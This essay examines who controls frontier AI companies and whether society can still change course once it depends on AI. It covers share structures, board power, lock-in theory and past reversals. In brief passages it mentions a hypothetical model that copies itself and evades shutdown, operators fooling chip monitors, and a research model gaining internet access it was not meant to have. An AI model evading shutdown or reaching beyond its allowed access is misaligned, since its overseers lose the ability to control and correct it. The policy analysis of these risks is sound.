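# Who should control frontier AI companies, and how hard it is to change course once society depends on AI

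## What it means to control an AI company

A frontier AI developer is one of the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which Alphabet owns; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026. China has several more, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Controlling such a company means deciding what it builds, which models it releases and to whom, and how much to test them first. Only a few people hold that power, and who they are depends on both company law and bargaining strength.

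### Owning, governing and managing

Owning a company, governing it and managing it are different things, though people often confuse them. Shareholders own the company. The board of directors governs it by appointing the chief executive, approving the largest decisions and supervising the rest. The chief executive and the other executives manage it from day to day. In a corner shop, one person does all three. Musk comes close to doing so at SpaceX, where he is the controlling shareholder, the chairman of the board and the chief executive. At most large companies, different people fill these roles, so control depends largely on how far shareholders can direct the board and the board can direct the executives.

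A share is a unit of ownership that normally carries a claim on the company's profits and a vote, chiefly on who sits on the board. A company can separate these rights by issuing more than one class of shares, each with its own voting and economic rights. Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026, has five classes, described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares carry the same claim on profits but no votes, except where the law requires them. The other three classes carry votes but no claim on profits. One belongs to a trust, one to the co-founders, and one to employees, who vote only on certain matters.

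Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the holders of Anthropic's Class N shares include Amazon and Google. These shares give them almost no say in who directs the company. Separating voting power from financial stake used to be less common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one share class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

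The size of an owner's stake doesn't determine who governs OpenAI either. When the company restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of it and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26%. Yet the Foundation appoints every director, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. In an ordinary corporation, such as Alphabet, they generally owe it to the company and its shareholders, so a director who wants to give up profit for safety must be able to defend the choice as good for them in the end. OpenAI and Anthropic are instead public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in the company's charter. Lévesque (2026)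 compares the three companies in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and doubts that the legal form changes much, arguing that all three end up resolving conflicts in favor of financial interest.

Even on paper, the balancing rule permits directors to do more than it requires of them. Anthropic concedes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that directors of a PBC may weigh the wider effects of deploying a system, but that the legal form does not by itself make them answerable to the public. OpenAI accepted a stricter rule for safety and security. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company, directors deciding those questions may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

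### How a decision to release a model gets made

When a company has trained a new model and wants to sell it, the shareholders don't vote on the release. They can elect directors, if their shares allow it, and they can sell their shares. The directors can set the policy on which tests a model must pass, and they could forbid a release outright, but a board that meets a few times a year will not normally vote on each product. The chief executive makes that decision or delegates it. Staff run the tests, write up the results, recommend safeguards and deploy the model. Everyone above the staff in this chain of authority depends on what the staff found and how much of it was passed up.

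OpenAI has written down more about who controls its decisions than most AI companies have. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, sits above them and can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, as the memorandum with the California Attorney General confirms.

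It is harder to tell who makes the final decision at Anthropic. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such a question. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

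Under OpenAI's process, a release that the chief executive has approved goes ahead unless somebody higher up steps in. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can interrupt a release, but only if it hears about a problem in time, understands it, and is willing to overrule the people who run the company.

### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to make a decision, or to appoint and remove those who make it. Effective control is the ability to get a decision carried out when others resist it. The same people usually have both, because most people go along with whoever the law puts in charge, but the difference becomes clear when there is a conflict.

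On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board had the legal right to do this, but employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Four days later, as Stokel-Walker recounts, Altman was returning and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving. The directors had formal control throughout, but they could not make the dismissal hold without staff to run the company or investors to fund it.

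An independent review attributed the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so this was not a case of a board trying and failing to stop a dangerous model. It is also a single case, under a company structure that OpenAI has since replaced, and a board that had lined up support beforehand might have prevailed. Still, choosing the chief executive is about the most basic thing a board does, and this board's decision was reversed within a week.

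Someone can also have practical control of a company without formal control. In early 2024 Musk, who then owned about 13% of the carmaker Tesla, wrote that he wanted about 25% of its votes before building it into a leader in AI. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the stake should be large enough for influence, "but not so much that I can't be overturned". A quarter of the votes is well short of formal control, but Musk evidently thought it would be enough, and it probably would be for a founder whom the other shareholders want to keep.

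### What accountability requires

Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain decisions to others who can judge them and impose a consequence. It has three parts:

- **Information.** The decision-maker has to disclose what was decided and why, in enough detail for others to check it.
- **Judgement.** Those others need the standing, the competence and the independence to say whether the decision was acceptable.
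- **Consequence.** They can do something about it that the decision-maker would rather avoid, such as a dismissal, a fine or a veto.

An arrangement that lacks any one of these may be useful, but it isn't accountability. People who buy Anthropic's Class A shares get a lot of information, because a listed company must publish detailed accounts and warnings about its risks, and they can form their own judgement. But Anthropic has told them, in a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, that they will generally not affect the outcome of any shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". They can sell their shares, and if enough of them do, the price falls, which hurts, but the directors keep their seats.

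Information is often the first part of control to fail. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little. Insiders can have the same trouble. OpenAI's directors complained that Altman had not been candid with them, which left them without the information they needed to supervise him. They then reached a judgement and removed him, but the removal was soon reversed.

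Accountability is also separate from control. The California Attorney General cannot choose any of OpenAI's directors. But senior managers must be available to meet that office at least quarterly, and the Foundation must give it 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes, such as a change to the company's mission. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review those changes, and can take a dispute to court in San Francisco. The agreement therefore provides all three parts of accountability, at least for the matters it covers. A founder with most of the votes, by contrast, has plenty of control but may have nobody inside the company to answer to.

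### Who can remove the chief executive

Dismissal is the bluntest consequence a chief executive can face. Ordinarily, shareholders elect the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Wang and Binnie, reporting on SpaceX's plans to sell shares, noted that boards typically keep this formal authority even where founders hold extra votes, although founders can use those votes to influence the outcome. The table therefore lists both the body that can dismiss the chief executive and the people who choose its members.

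| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time |
| Anthropic | The board | A trust elects four of the seven directors; the co-founders' votes decide the other three |
| Alphabet | The board | Shareholders; the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the shares with extra votes |
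| Meta | The board | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has about 60% of the votes |
| SpaceX (owns xAI) | Holders of Class B shares | Nobody; Musk, the chief executive, owns most of these shares |
| Alibaba (China) | The board | Shareholders; a partnership of senior managers nominates a majority of directors |

SpaceX is the exception among these companies because its directors have no formal right to remove Musk, so a board revolt like OpenAI's could not begin there. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that only a vote of the Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Musk held 93.6% of those shares, according to *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026). Meta's board does have the right to remove Zuckerberg, but he could vote out any director who tried to use it, even though he owns only about 13% of the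 company.

OpenAI and Anthropic put someone other than the chief executive in charge of choosing most or all of the directors. It is unclear how much distance this creates at OpenAI, because most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plans, warns that the Foundation's power to hire and fire would mean little if people on both boards became loyal mainly to the company. Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

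Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, and four of its seven directors could dismiss the chief executive if a simple majority is enough. That is more separation than any other company in the table has. But the founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust by acting together, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

### Leverage without votes

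Many people with no vote in a frontier AI developer can still make its leaders change their minds. Suppliers of computing power are the obvious case, because a developer cannot train or run models without chips. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because leases are only part of what it has promised to buy.

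One of the suppliers is SpaceX, which Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). So Musk controls both a competitor of Anthropic and a company that Anthropic relies on to operate. But a large customer has leverage too. Three months of payments at that rate come to $3.75 billion, and SpaceX's entire revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.69 billion. Either company could badly hurt the other by ending the deal, but it would also hurt itself. Similarly, a business that buys a great deal of AI from one developer can use the threat of leaving as leverage only if a rival's model would meet its needs.

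Key employees have a simpler threat, which is to quit. SpaceX warned investors that none of its key employees has a fixed-term contract. Employees can use this leverage for different ends. In 2023, OpenAI's staff acted together to bring back a chief executive whom the board had tried to hold to account, and other employees might one day use their leverage to stop a release.

Governments can exert the most control, because they write the laws under which all the others operate. They can also bargain with companies. OpenAI's original plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with only a minority shareholder's control over the business. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware owned no shares, but they could object to the restructuring. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that they won before agreeing not to object, including the nonprofit's power to appoint the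 directors and its committee's power to halt a release.

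## The argument that the window for changing course is narrowing

The Attorneys General of California and Delaware won their concessions at a moment when OpenAI needed something from them. Many people who worry about AI companies doubt that governments will stay in such a strong position. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, a think-tank analysis aimed mainly at European policymakers, puts the worry in general terms: as companies deploy more capable AI faster, the opportunity to establish basic rules and safety standards shrinks. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

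1. People, firms and governments that use AI come to depend on it.
2. The more they depend on it, the more it costs to change course.
3. Their dependence also gives AI developers money and political influence, which the developers can use to resist constraints.
4. Clear evidence of harm arrives late, after much of this has already happened.
5. So governments should set the constraints they may need early, before they can be sure of needing them.

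How convincing this argument is depends on what "changing course" means. A government might want to withdraw an AI product that people already use, stop developers from training more capable models, or change who runs the companies. Dependence is a much bigger obstacle to withdrawing a product than to the other two. People can keep using today's models while the law forbids training more capable ones, and most customers wouldn't notice a change of directors.

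### When use becomes dependence

Users depend on a technology to the extent that they would be worse off with the next best alternative, however much they use it. Someone who has a chatbot polish their emails would lose a few minutes a day without it, but a firm that has dismissed the people who used to do the work AI now does would lose much more.

People who use AI come to depend on it mainly when they stop maintaining the alternative. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of Duolingo, the language-learning company, which required its teams to prove that AI could not do a job before hiring a person for it. Duolingo also planned to gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. Once the contractors have found other jobs and the people who knew how to manage them have left, going back means rebuilding a department. The first premise is true of firms that reorganize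 like this, but it is much weaker for the many people who have simply added AI to what they did before.

### Why dependence makes change expensive

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know what those effects will be and be able to change the technology. Early on they can change it but don't know enough, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

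Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. The pollution is now obvious, but cars have become hard to change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that Collingridge attributed this rigidity to interdependence. Other technologies adapt to the first one, so changing it means changing them too. A bank that builds its fraud checks, call center and software tools around one family of AI models is in a similar position, since it would have to retest all three if the models went away.

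The economic historian Paul David was interested in how a whole industry can settle on something that nobody chose. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, tells the story of the typewriter keyboard. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival makers soon offered more sensible layouts. Then touch typing arrived, and from the start people taught it on QWERTY. By the mid-1890s the industry was converging on that layout. David gives three causes:

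- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typewriter is worth little to an office that cannot find typists who know its layout.
- **Economies of scale.** Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each new machine made QWERTY a better thing to learn.
- **Investment that is hard to undo.** Typists could not cheaply retrain. Manufacturers could cheaply rearrange the keys, so the machines adapted to the people.

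Everyone in this story acts sensibly, yet the industry ends up with a layout designed partly to stop early machines from jamming. How much harm this did is disputed. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reports that the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the experiments favoring the rival Dvorak keyboard, found them dubious, and cited other studies that put its advantage at two to six percent at most. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that a standard can outlast its original reason, though it does little to show that the result is a disaster.

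Arthur (1983) expressed the same idea mathematically in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the customers prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them. A customer who prefers A values it at a + r·n(A), where n(A) is the number of people who have already adopted A and r is the value each adoption adds, and values B at b + r·n(B). That customer will choose B once B's lead, n(B) − n(A), exceeds (a − b)/r. In Puffert's numerical version, a customer's favorite starts at 10 and the alternative at 8, and each gains 0.1 with every adoption. A lead of more than 20 adoptions then makes everyone choose the leader, and chance determines which technology gets that lead.

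In a second version of the model, reversal becomes more expensive the longer it is delayed. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 but gains 0.3, so every newcomer picks A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had picked it. A government could fix this by paying newcomers to choose B until B caught up. If it starts at once, it has to subsidize 20 newcomers, at a total cost of about 63. If it waits until 90 people have adopted A, it has to subsidize 50, at a total cost of about 383.

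These results rest on assumptions that only partly fit AI. Arthur assumes that technologies have no owners and that customers don't look ahead. Liebowitz and Margolis objected that an owner of B who knew it would be better in the end could sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. AI models do have owners, who can afford to lose money for years, so a good model is less likely to lose to a bad one through bad luck. But the owner of a worse model can sell below cost too, and Puffert replied to Liebowitz and Margolis that people often can't tell in time which new technology will turn out better.

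Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, argued in *Networks of Power* (1983) that a large technical system gains momentum as it accumulates machines, buildings, organizations and trained people, all set up to keep growing in the same direction. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that he saw technology's development as the result of social pressures as well as technical possibilities. But a young system is easier for society to shape than a mature one. In an earlier essay, Hughes described how the German chemical company BASF built up plants and expertise for making nitrogen compounds at high pressure during the First World War, then looked for other things to make the same way, including petrol from coal.

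Organizations with momentum also resist anything that would make their investment worthless. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, reports that the American inventor Elmer Sperry rarely found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital, so he often had to found a new company for each new invention.

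The mechanisms need different remedies. If other systems have adapted to AI, as Collingridge would expect, standard connections between those systems and AI models would make a model easier to replace. Retraining users would help with the lock-in that David describes, and supporting a rival early would help with the kind that Arthur describes. None of these would do much to slow the momentum that Hughes describes, because an AI developer with thousands of researchers and hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments will look for ways to use them. To slow that momentum, a government would have to limit the developer's growth.

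Genus and Stirling list the signs Collingridge looked for in technologies that become hard to change: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and reliance on specialized infrastructure. Frontier AI's data centers have all of these, but its models don't, since developers replace them every few months and a business can often switch between them without much work. The second premise therefore holds better for the industry's overall direction than for any particular product.

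The argument also holds better for withdrawing AI than for limiting it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says that governments restraining the development of more dangerous systems should ideally let people keep running existing models, because this would make the restraints less economically damaging and less politically difficult. Some damage and difficulty would remain, because investors have funded new data centers in the expectation that AI will keep improving.

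### Money, influence and leverage

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, expects AI companies to lobby against restraint much as they lobby against regulation now. Their leaders got where they are partly by believing in the benefits of advanced AI, and they stand to gain enormously from building it. Barnett argues that dependence on AI and the companies' influence make each other worse. The Centre for Future Generations describes one way this could happen. Large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw their services from whole regions as a negotiating tactic, and such threats are more effective when people can't easily do without the service.

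Influence can also reach the experts a government relies on. Genus and Stirling recount the Kehoe problem, named after the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. His findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. A few well-funded experts dominated the field, and critics had trouble getting a hearing. Something similar could easily happen with frontier AI, because much of the expertise is inside the companies that build it.

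But dependence also gives the public a reason to act. Governments imposed strict rules on railways, electricity and telephones largely because people could not do without them. Barnett also points out that job losses and misuse could turn voters against AI, however much the companies spend. Dependence seems to give developers more leverage, but whether they would get their way is much less certain.

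*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more radical argument, that AI could take away ordinary people's leverage over governments and companies. Both have had to take account of people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. That need has also helped give votes and legal rights their force. If AI does the work more cheaply, a state can draw its revenue from AI companies instead of wages, and it no longer needs officials or police officers who might refuse an order. These losses of influence would reinforce each other, because whoever gains economic power can use it to shape laws and culture. Unlike a deliberate seizure of power with AI, this could happen without anyone planning it.

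The employee revolt that brought Altman back to OpenAI is a small example of the leverage people could lose. A walkout would do much less harm to a developer whose models did most of its employees' work.

Collingridge and the others explain why change becomes expensive. Kulveit and colleagues address a different problem by explaining how the people who want change might lose the ability to insist on it. Voters would keep formal control of their government but lose effective control, to use the same terms as for companies.

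Political power may not follow labor so closely. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid of them. But pensioners live in societies that still need workers, and nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly anyone's labor matters. The nearest comparison may be states that live off oil revenue, many of which are not very accountable to their citizens. Norway is accountable, but it was already a stable democracy when it found its oil. If that comparison is right, people can keep control even when their labor isn't needed, provided that strong institutions are in place first, which would favor acting early.

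### How late the evidence comes

People do control some technologies, which would be impossible if Collingridge's dilemma were literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how the dilemma has worked out in practice, distinguishes cases by how much people knew and how much power they had to act. New technologies often cause familiar harms. A new kind of factory may emit a gas whose effects chemists have understood for decades, and regulators can deal with the gas even if they know little about the factory. In aviation and nuclear power, the risks were harder to calculate, but there were few operators and everyone feared an accident, so engineers built in several layers of protection.

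Control has been slower and more contentious when people first had to discover how a technology does harm. In the 1970s, for example, chemists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Control has also been hard when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when one name covers many different things. The article puts artificial intelligence in this last group, along with synthetic biology and nanotechnology. AI's dangers vary so much between uses that a rule for "AI" is likely to cover too much or too little.

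Some of AI's harms are familiar, though, such as fraud, hacking and job losses. These have victims who can complain, so governments don't have to wait decades to find out about them. The premise is stronger for the dangers that concern Barnett most. Before a developer trains a model, nobody can say exactly what it will be able to do. Nobody can say exactly how many untraceable chips would be too many either, or how to tell whether a system could drive AI research to a dangerous level by itself. So governments may not find out where the danger threshold was until they have crossed it.

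Early evidence doesn't guarantee early action. People knew that lead was poisonous long before anyone put it in petrol, and in 1924 several workers died making the lead additive. Companies kept selling the additive for decades, with the help of experts who declared ordinary exposure safe. Evidence strong enough to end the argument tends to arrive late, and the people with the most to lose can delay it by continuing to argue.

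### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett asks what could stop governments from restraining AI if they one day decided they had to. The paper starts from a plan in which governments would cap the computing power used to train any model, gather AI chips into data centers that inspectors can monitor, track the production of new chips, restrict research that would undermine the cap, and check one another's compliance. Barnett identifies 15 developments, or pathways, that could make the plan harder or impossible to carry out, and rates how reversible each one would be.

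| Pathway | What would happen | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of existing chips | Smugglers, secretive states or many small buyers hold too many | Difficult |
| Losing track of new chips | Production spreads beyond a few factories | Difficult |
| Subversion of chip monitoring | Operators fool the monitors, or rivals stop trusting them | Reversible |
| Distributed training | Developers train one large model across many small sites | Difficult |
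| Algorithmic progress | A dangerous model takes less and less computing power to train | Almost impossible |
| New methods and longer running times | Models become dangerous without a huge training run | Almost impossible |
| Failure of research restrictions | Researchers move abroad, work in secret or hand the work to AI | Difficult |
| Development of a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
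| Release of a dangerous model | Anyone with a few chips can run it | Almost impossible |
| Release of an autonomous model | It copies itself and evades attempts to shut it down | Almost impossible |
| Societal dependence and public support | Restraint becomes costly and unpopular | Difficult |
| AI company influence | Companies lobby and campaign against restraint | Reversible |
| Refusal of international verification | Major powers will not let inspectors in | Reversible |
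| Lack of deterrence and enforcement | States don't expect to be punished for cheating | Reversible |
| Geopolitical changes | More countries matter, or the US and China go to war | Difficult |

In total, Barnett considers five pathways almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. These are his judgements, and the paper gives no method for arriving at them. Someone else could reasonably rate several pathways differently. It isn't obvious, for example, that the political influence of a very rich industry is easier to undo than the spread of chip factories.

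However, the reasoning behind the five worst ratings is fairly strong. All of them involve software or knowledge, which people can copy and cannot reliably destroy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it, and the files of the leading open models are only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk. Barnett also cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the low end, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 of the same chips in five years. At the high end, it would take about three in two years.

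None of those five pathways has much to do with dependence. The most urgent part of Barnett's case is that dangerous models, and the means to make them, could get out of reach, which would still be a concern if hardly anyone relied on AI. Dependence, the usual focus of the narrowing-window argument, is in the middle category, and company influence is in the mildest. Barnett also notes that the analysis applies less directly to softer kinds of control, such as legal liability or a duty to report test results. The paper does not show that people will soon be unable to change how AI companies are governed.

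### Whether it pays to act early

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because early constraints also have drawbacks and may turn out to be unnecessary. A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on.

Suppose that acting now costs c. The constraint proves necessary with probability p. If the government waits and does turn out to need the constraint, then with probability q it has become impossible to impose, which causes a loss of L. Otherwise the government can still impose it, at a higher cost K. The expected cost of waiting is the probability of needing the constraint multiplied by the average cost of having waited, so the government should act now if

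c < p[(1 − q)K + qL]

For illustration, suppose c is 1, p is 0.2, K is 4 and L is 50. If q, the chance that waiting makes the constraint impossible, is 10 percent, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 50) = 1.72. This is more than 1, so the government should act now. If q is zero, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the government should wait, even though the constraint would cost four times as much later. The two options have the same expected cost when q is about 2 percent.

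In this example, a small risk of losing the option to change course is enough to justify acting early, but a rising cost of change is not. The case for acting early therefore depends heavily on whether dependence makes change impossible or only raises its cost. Entrenchment by itself mostly raises K, while Barnett's five worst pathways raise q. The size of the loss also matters. If L were 10 instead of 50, the chance of losing the option would have to be about 17 percent to justify acting early.

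The formula overstates the benefit of acting early in one respect, because it assumes that the early constraint works. If the constraint has an even chance of being right, and a government that chooses wrongly is no better off than if it had waited, the benefit of acting early falls from 1.72 to 0.86. The government should then wait after all.

A third option is to spend a little now to keep the choice open. If spending 0.1 now would eliminate the risk of losing that choice, the government's total expected cost would be 0.9, less than if it acted now or simply waited. Most of Barnett's recommendations are of this kind. They include tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor data centers, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and building trust between the US and China. None of these would halt AI development, but they would make it easier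 to halt later.

Collingridge would have rejected the whole calculation. He thought that people act under ignorance in the early days of a technology, meaning that they cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. He advised preferring decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He did not conclude that governments should regulate early and hard.

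Croy objects that this advice needs the predictions that Collingridge rules out. Flexibility costs money, and someone has to decide how much of it to buy. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, or the damage from not monitoring it. If people know nothing about the future, they have no more reason to choose the flexible option than any other. Croy thinks ignorance comes in degrees, and this seems right for AI. Nobody knows p or q to within a few percent, but people know that it is easier to recall a model from a company's own servers than from a million private computers.

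### Technologies that governments did reverse

Governments have undone some entrenched arrangements. Refiners began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and half a century later most American cars ran on it. The US started to phase it out in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles from 1996. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. The phase-out of CFCs was faster. Two chemists published a warning about the ozone layer in 1974, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and rich countries had ended almost all production by 1996. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, after the company had dominated the American telephone network for most of the century. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone business, which became seven separate regional companies.

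These cases show that reversal doesn't always get harder over time. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so new cars fitted with them needed unleaded petrol, and leaded petrol could disappear along with the older cars. Chemical companies that developed substitutes for CFCs then had a reason to want CFCs gone. In the formula, a good substitute lowers K, sometimes below its starting value. The breakup of AT&T is the closest parallel to changing who controls an AI company, and customers kept their telephones throughout.

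People who want to act early can reply that all of this took a long time. Americans breathed lead from car exhausts for some seventy years, and no later ban could undo the harm to those exposed as children. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts late regulation as a success only if nature can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. The ozone layer has met that condition so far, but a dangerous model that anyone can download would not. Reversals can also be undone. By the end of 2006, one of the seven regional companies created by AT&T's breakup had bought three of the others and AT&T itself, and had taken AT&T's name.

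### Early rules can become entrenched too

People also adapt to laws. Companies hire compliance staff, lawyers specialize and regulators build careers, and all of them then have reasons to prefer the rules they know. The Centre for Future Generations argues urgently that the window is closing, but it also worries that the European Union's AI Act came too early. The Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. It may lock European institutions into an approach that does not fit how AI develops, and it leaves out defense, disruption to the labor market and the concentration of power.

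Governments may also write early rules for the wrong reasons. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* that states worsen the dilemma by using AI law to gain an advantage over one another. They justify export controls, subsidies and investment screening as protection against risk, but these measures split the world into blocs that learn less from each other's experience.

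The usual reply is to make the rules easy to change. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, recommends "experimental governance," in which regulators and developers start working together early and keep testing and adjusting what they do. This applies Collingridge's advice about technology to law. But rules that are easy to improve are also easy to weaken, and if the third premise is right, the companies that want to weaken them will keep gaining power.

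A partial solution is to make some parts of a rule harder to change than others. Legislators could firmly settle who has the right to inspect an AI company, what it must disclose and who can stop a release, and leave the technical thresholds for regulators to revise as they learn more. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General roughly follows this approach. It does little to define a safe model, but it gives the Attorney General's office powers to question and challenge the company. Those powers will still be useful if today's ideas about AI safety turn out to be wrong.

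### Competition between suppliers

When several companies sell similar models, customers and governments can leave any one of them, which is a good objection to the idea that a particular developer will become untouchable. A regulator that suspends one company's model does much less damage if customers can switch to another within days. A company's threat to withdraw from a region also loses most of its force when a rival would gladly take over the business.

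Competition between AI companies is a weaker objection to the idea that people will depend on AI itself. The typewriter makers of the 1890s competed fiercely, and their competition spread QWERTY because each could win customers by offering the keyboard that typists already knew. AI companies that make it easy to switch between them are likewise competing for customers who have already reorganized their work around AI. Collingridge went further and counted competition among the obstacles to control. As Genus and Stirling explain, he thought that rivals can become so absorbed in improving the same technology that they stop exploring alternatives.

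Competition also makes it harder for any developer to delay a model for safety reasons on its own, since it may lose customers to one that doesn't. A government could probably close a single frontier developer for a month without stopping its customers' work, as long as the others had enough spare computing power to take them on, but closing all of them at once would stop that work.

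## Attempts to withdraw technology that people had come to rely on

No government has yet closed a frontier AI developer, but companies and governments have withdrawn AI on a smaller scale. How hard this was depended mostly on what they were withdrawing. Customers lose nothing when a developer halts a training run, and users who lose a released product may have others to turn to. A customer that drops one supplier has to rebuild whatever it had attached to the old product. A society that gave up AI altogether would have no supplier to switch to. People who worry that there will be no way back usually have this last case in mind.

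### Pausing a training run

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work twice in the second half of 2026. In August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for doing well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many other jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

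OpenAI's second pause ran from September 20 to October 1 and covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models. A research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed frontier training without a live internet connection, as it explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Customers kept every product they already had, so few people outside the company had a reason to resist the pause. OpenAI bore most of the burden. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI also lost time to rivals who carried on. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevent the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. The delay can't have been very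 long, because by December a version of Astra was OpenAI's strongest public model.

OpenAI has also made pausing more routine. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes rules under which automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they must stop the run.

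All of this was voluntary and brief. A year-long pause would be harder for a company with computing commitments like Anthropic's $417 billion in leases. The company would owe rent throughout, though it could use some of the chips to serve existing customers.

### Withdrawing a released product

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's standard model, from the menu. GPT-5 was more capable, but many users had become attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. The next day Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and they had it back within a week. OpenAI later gave two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. People protested again, but OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

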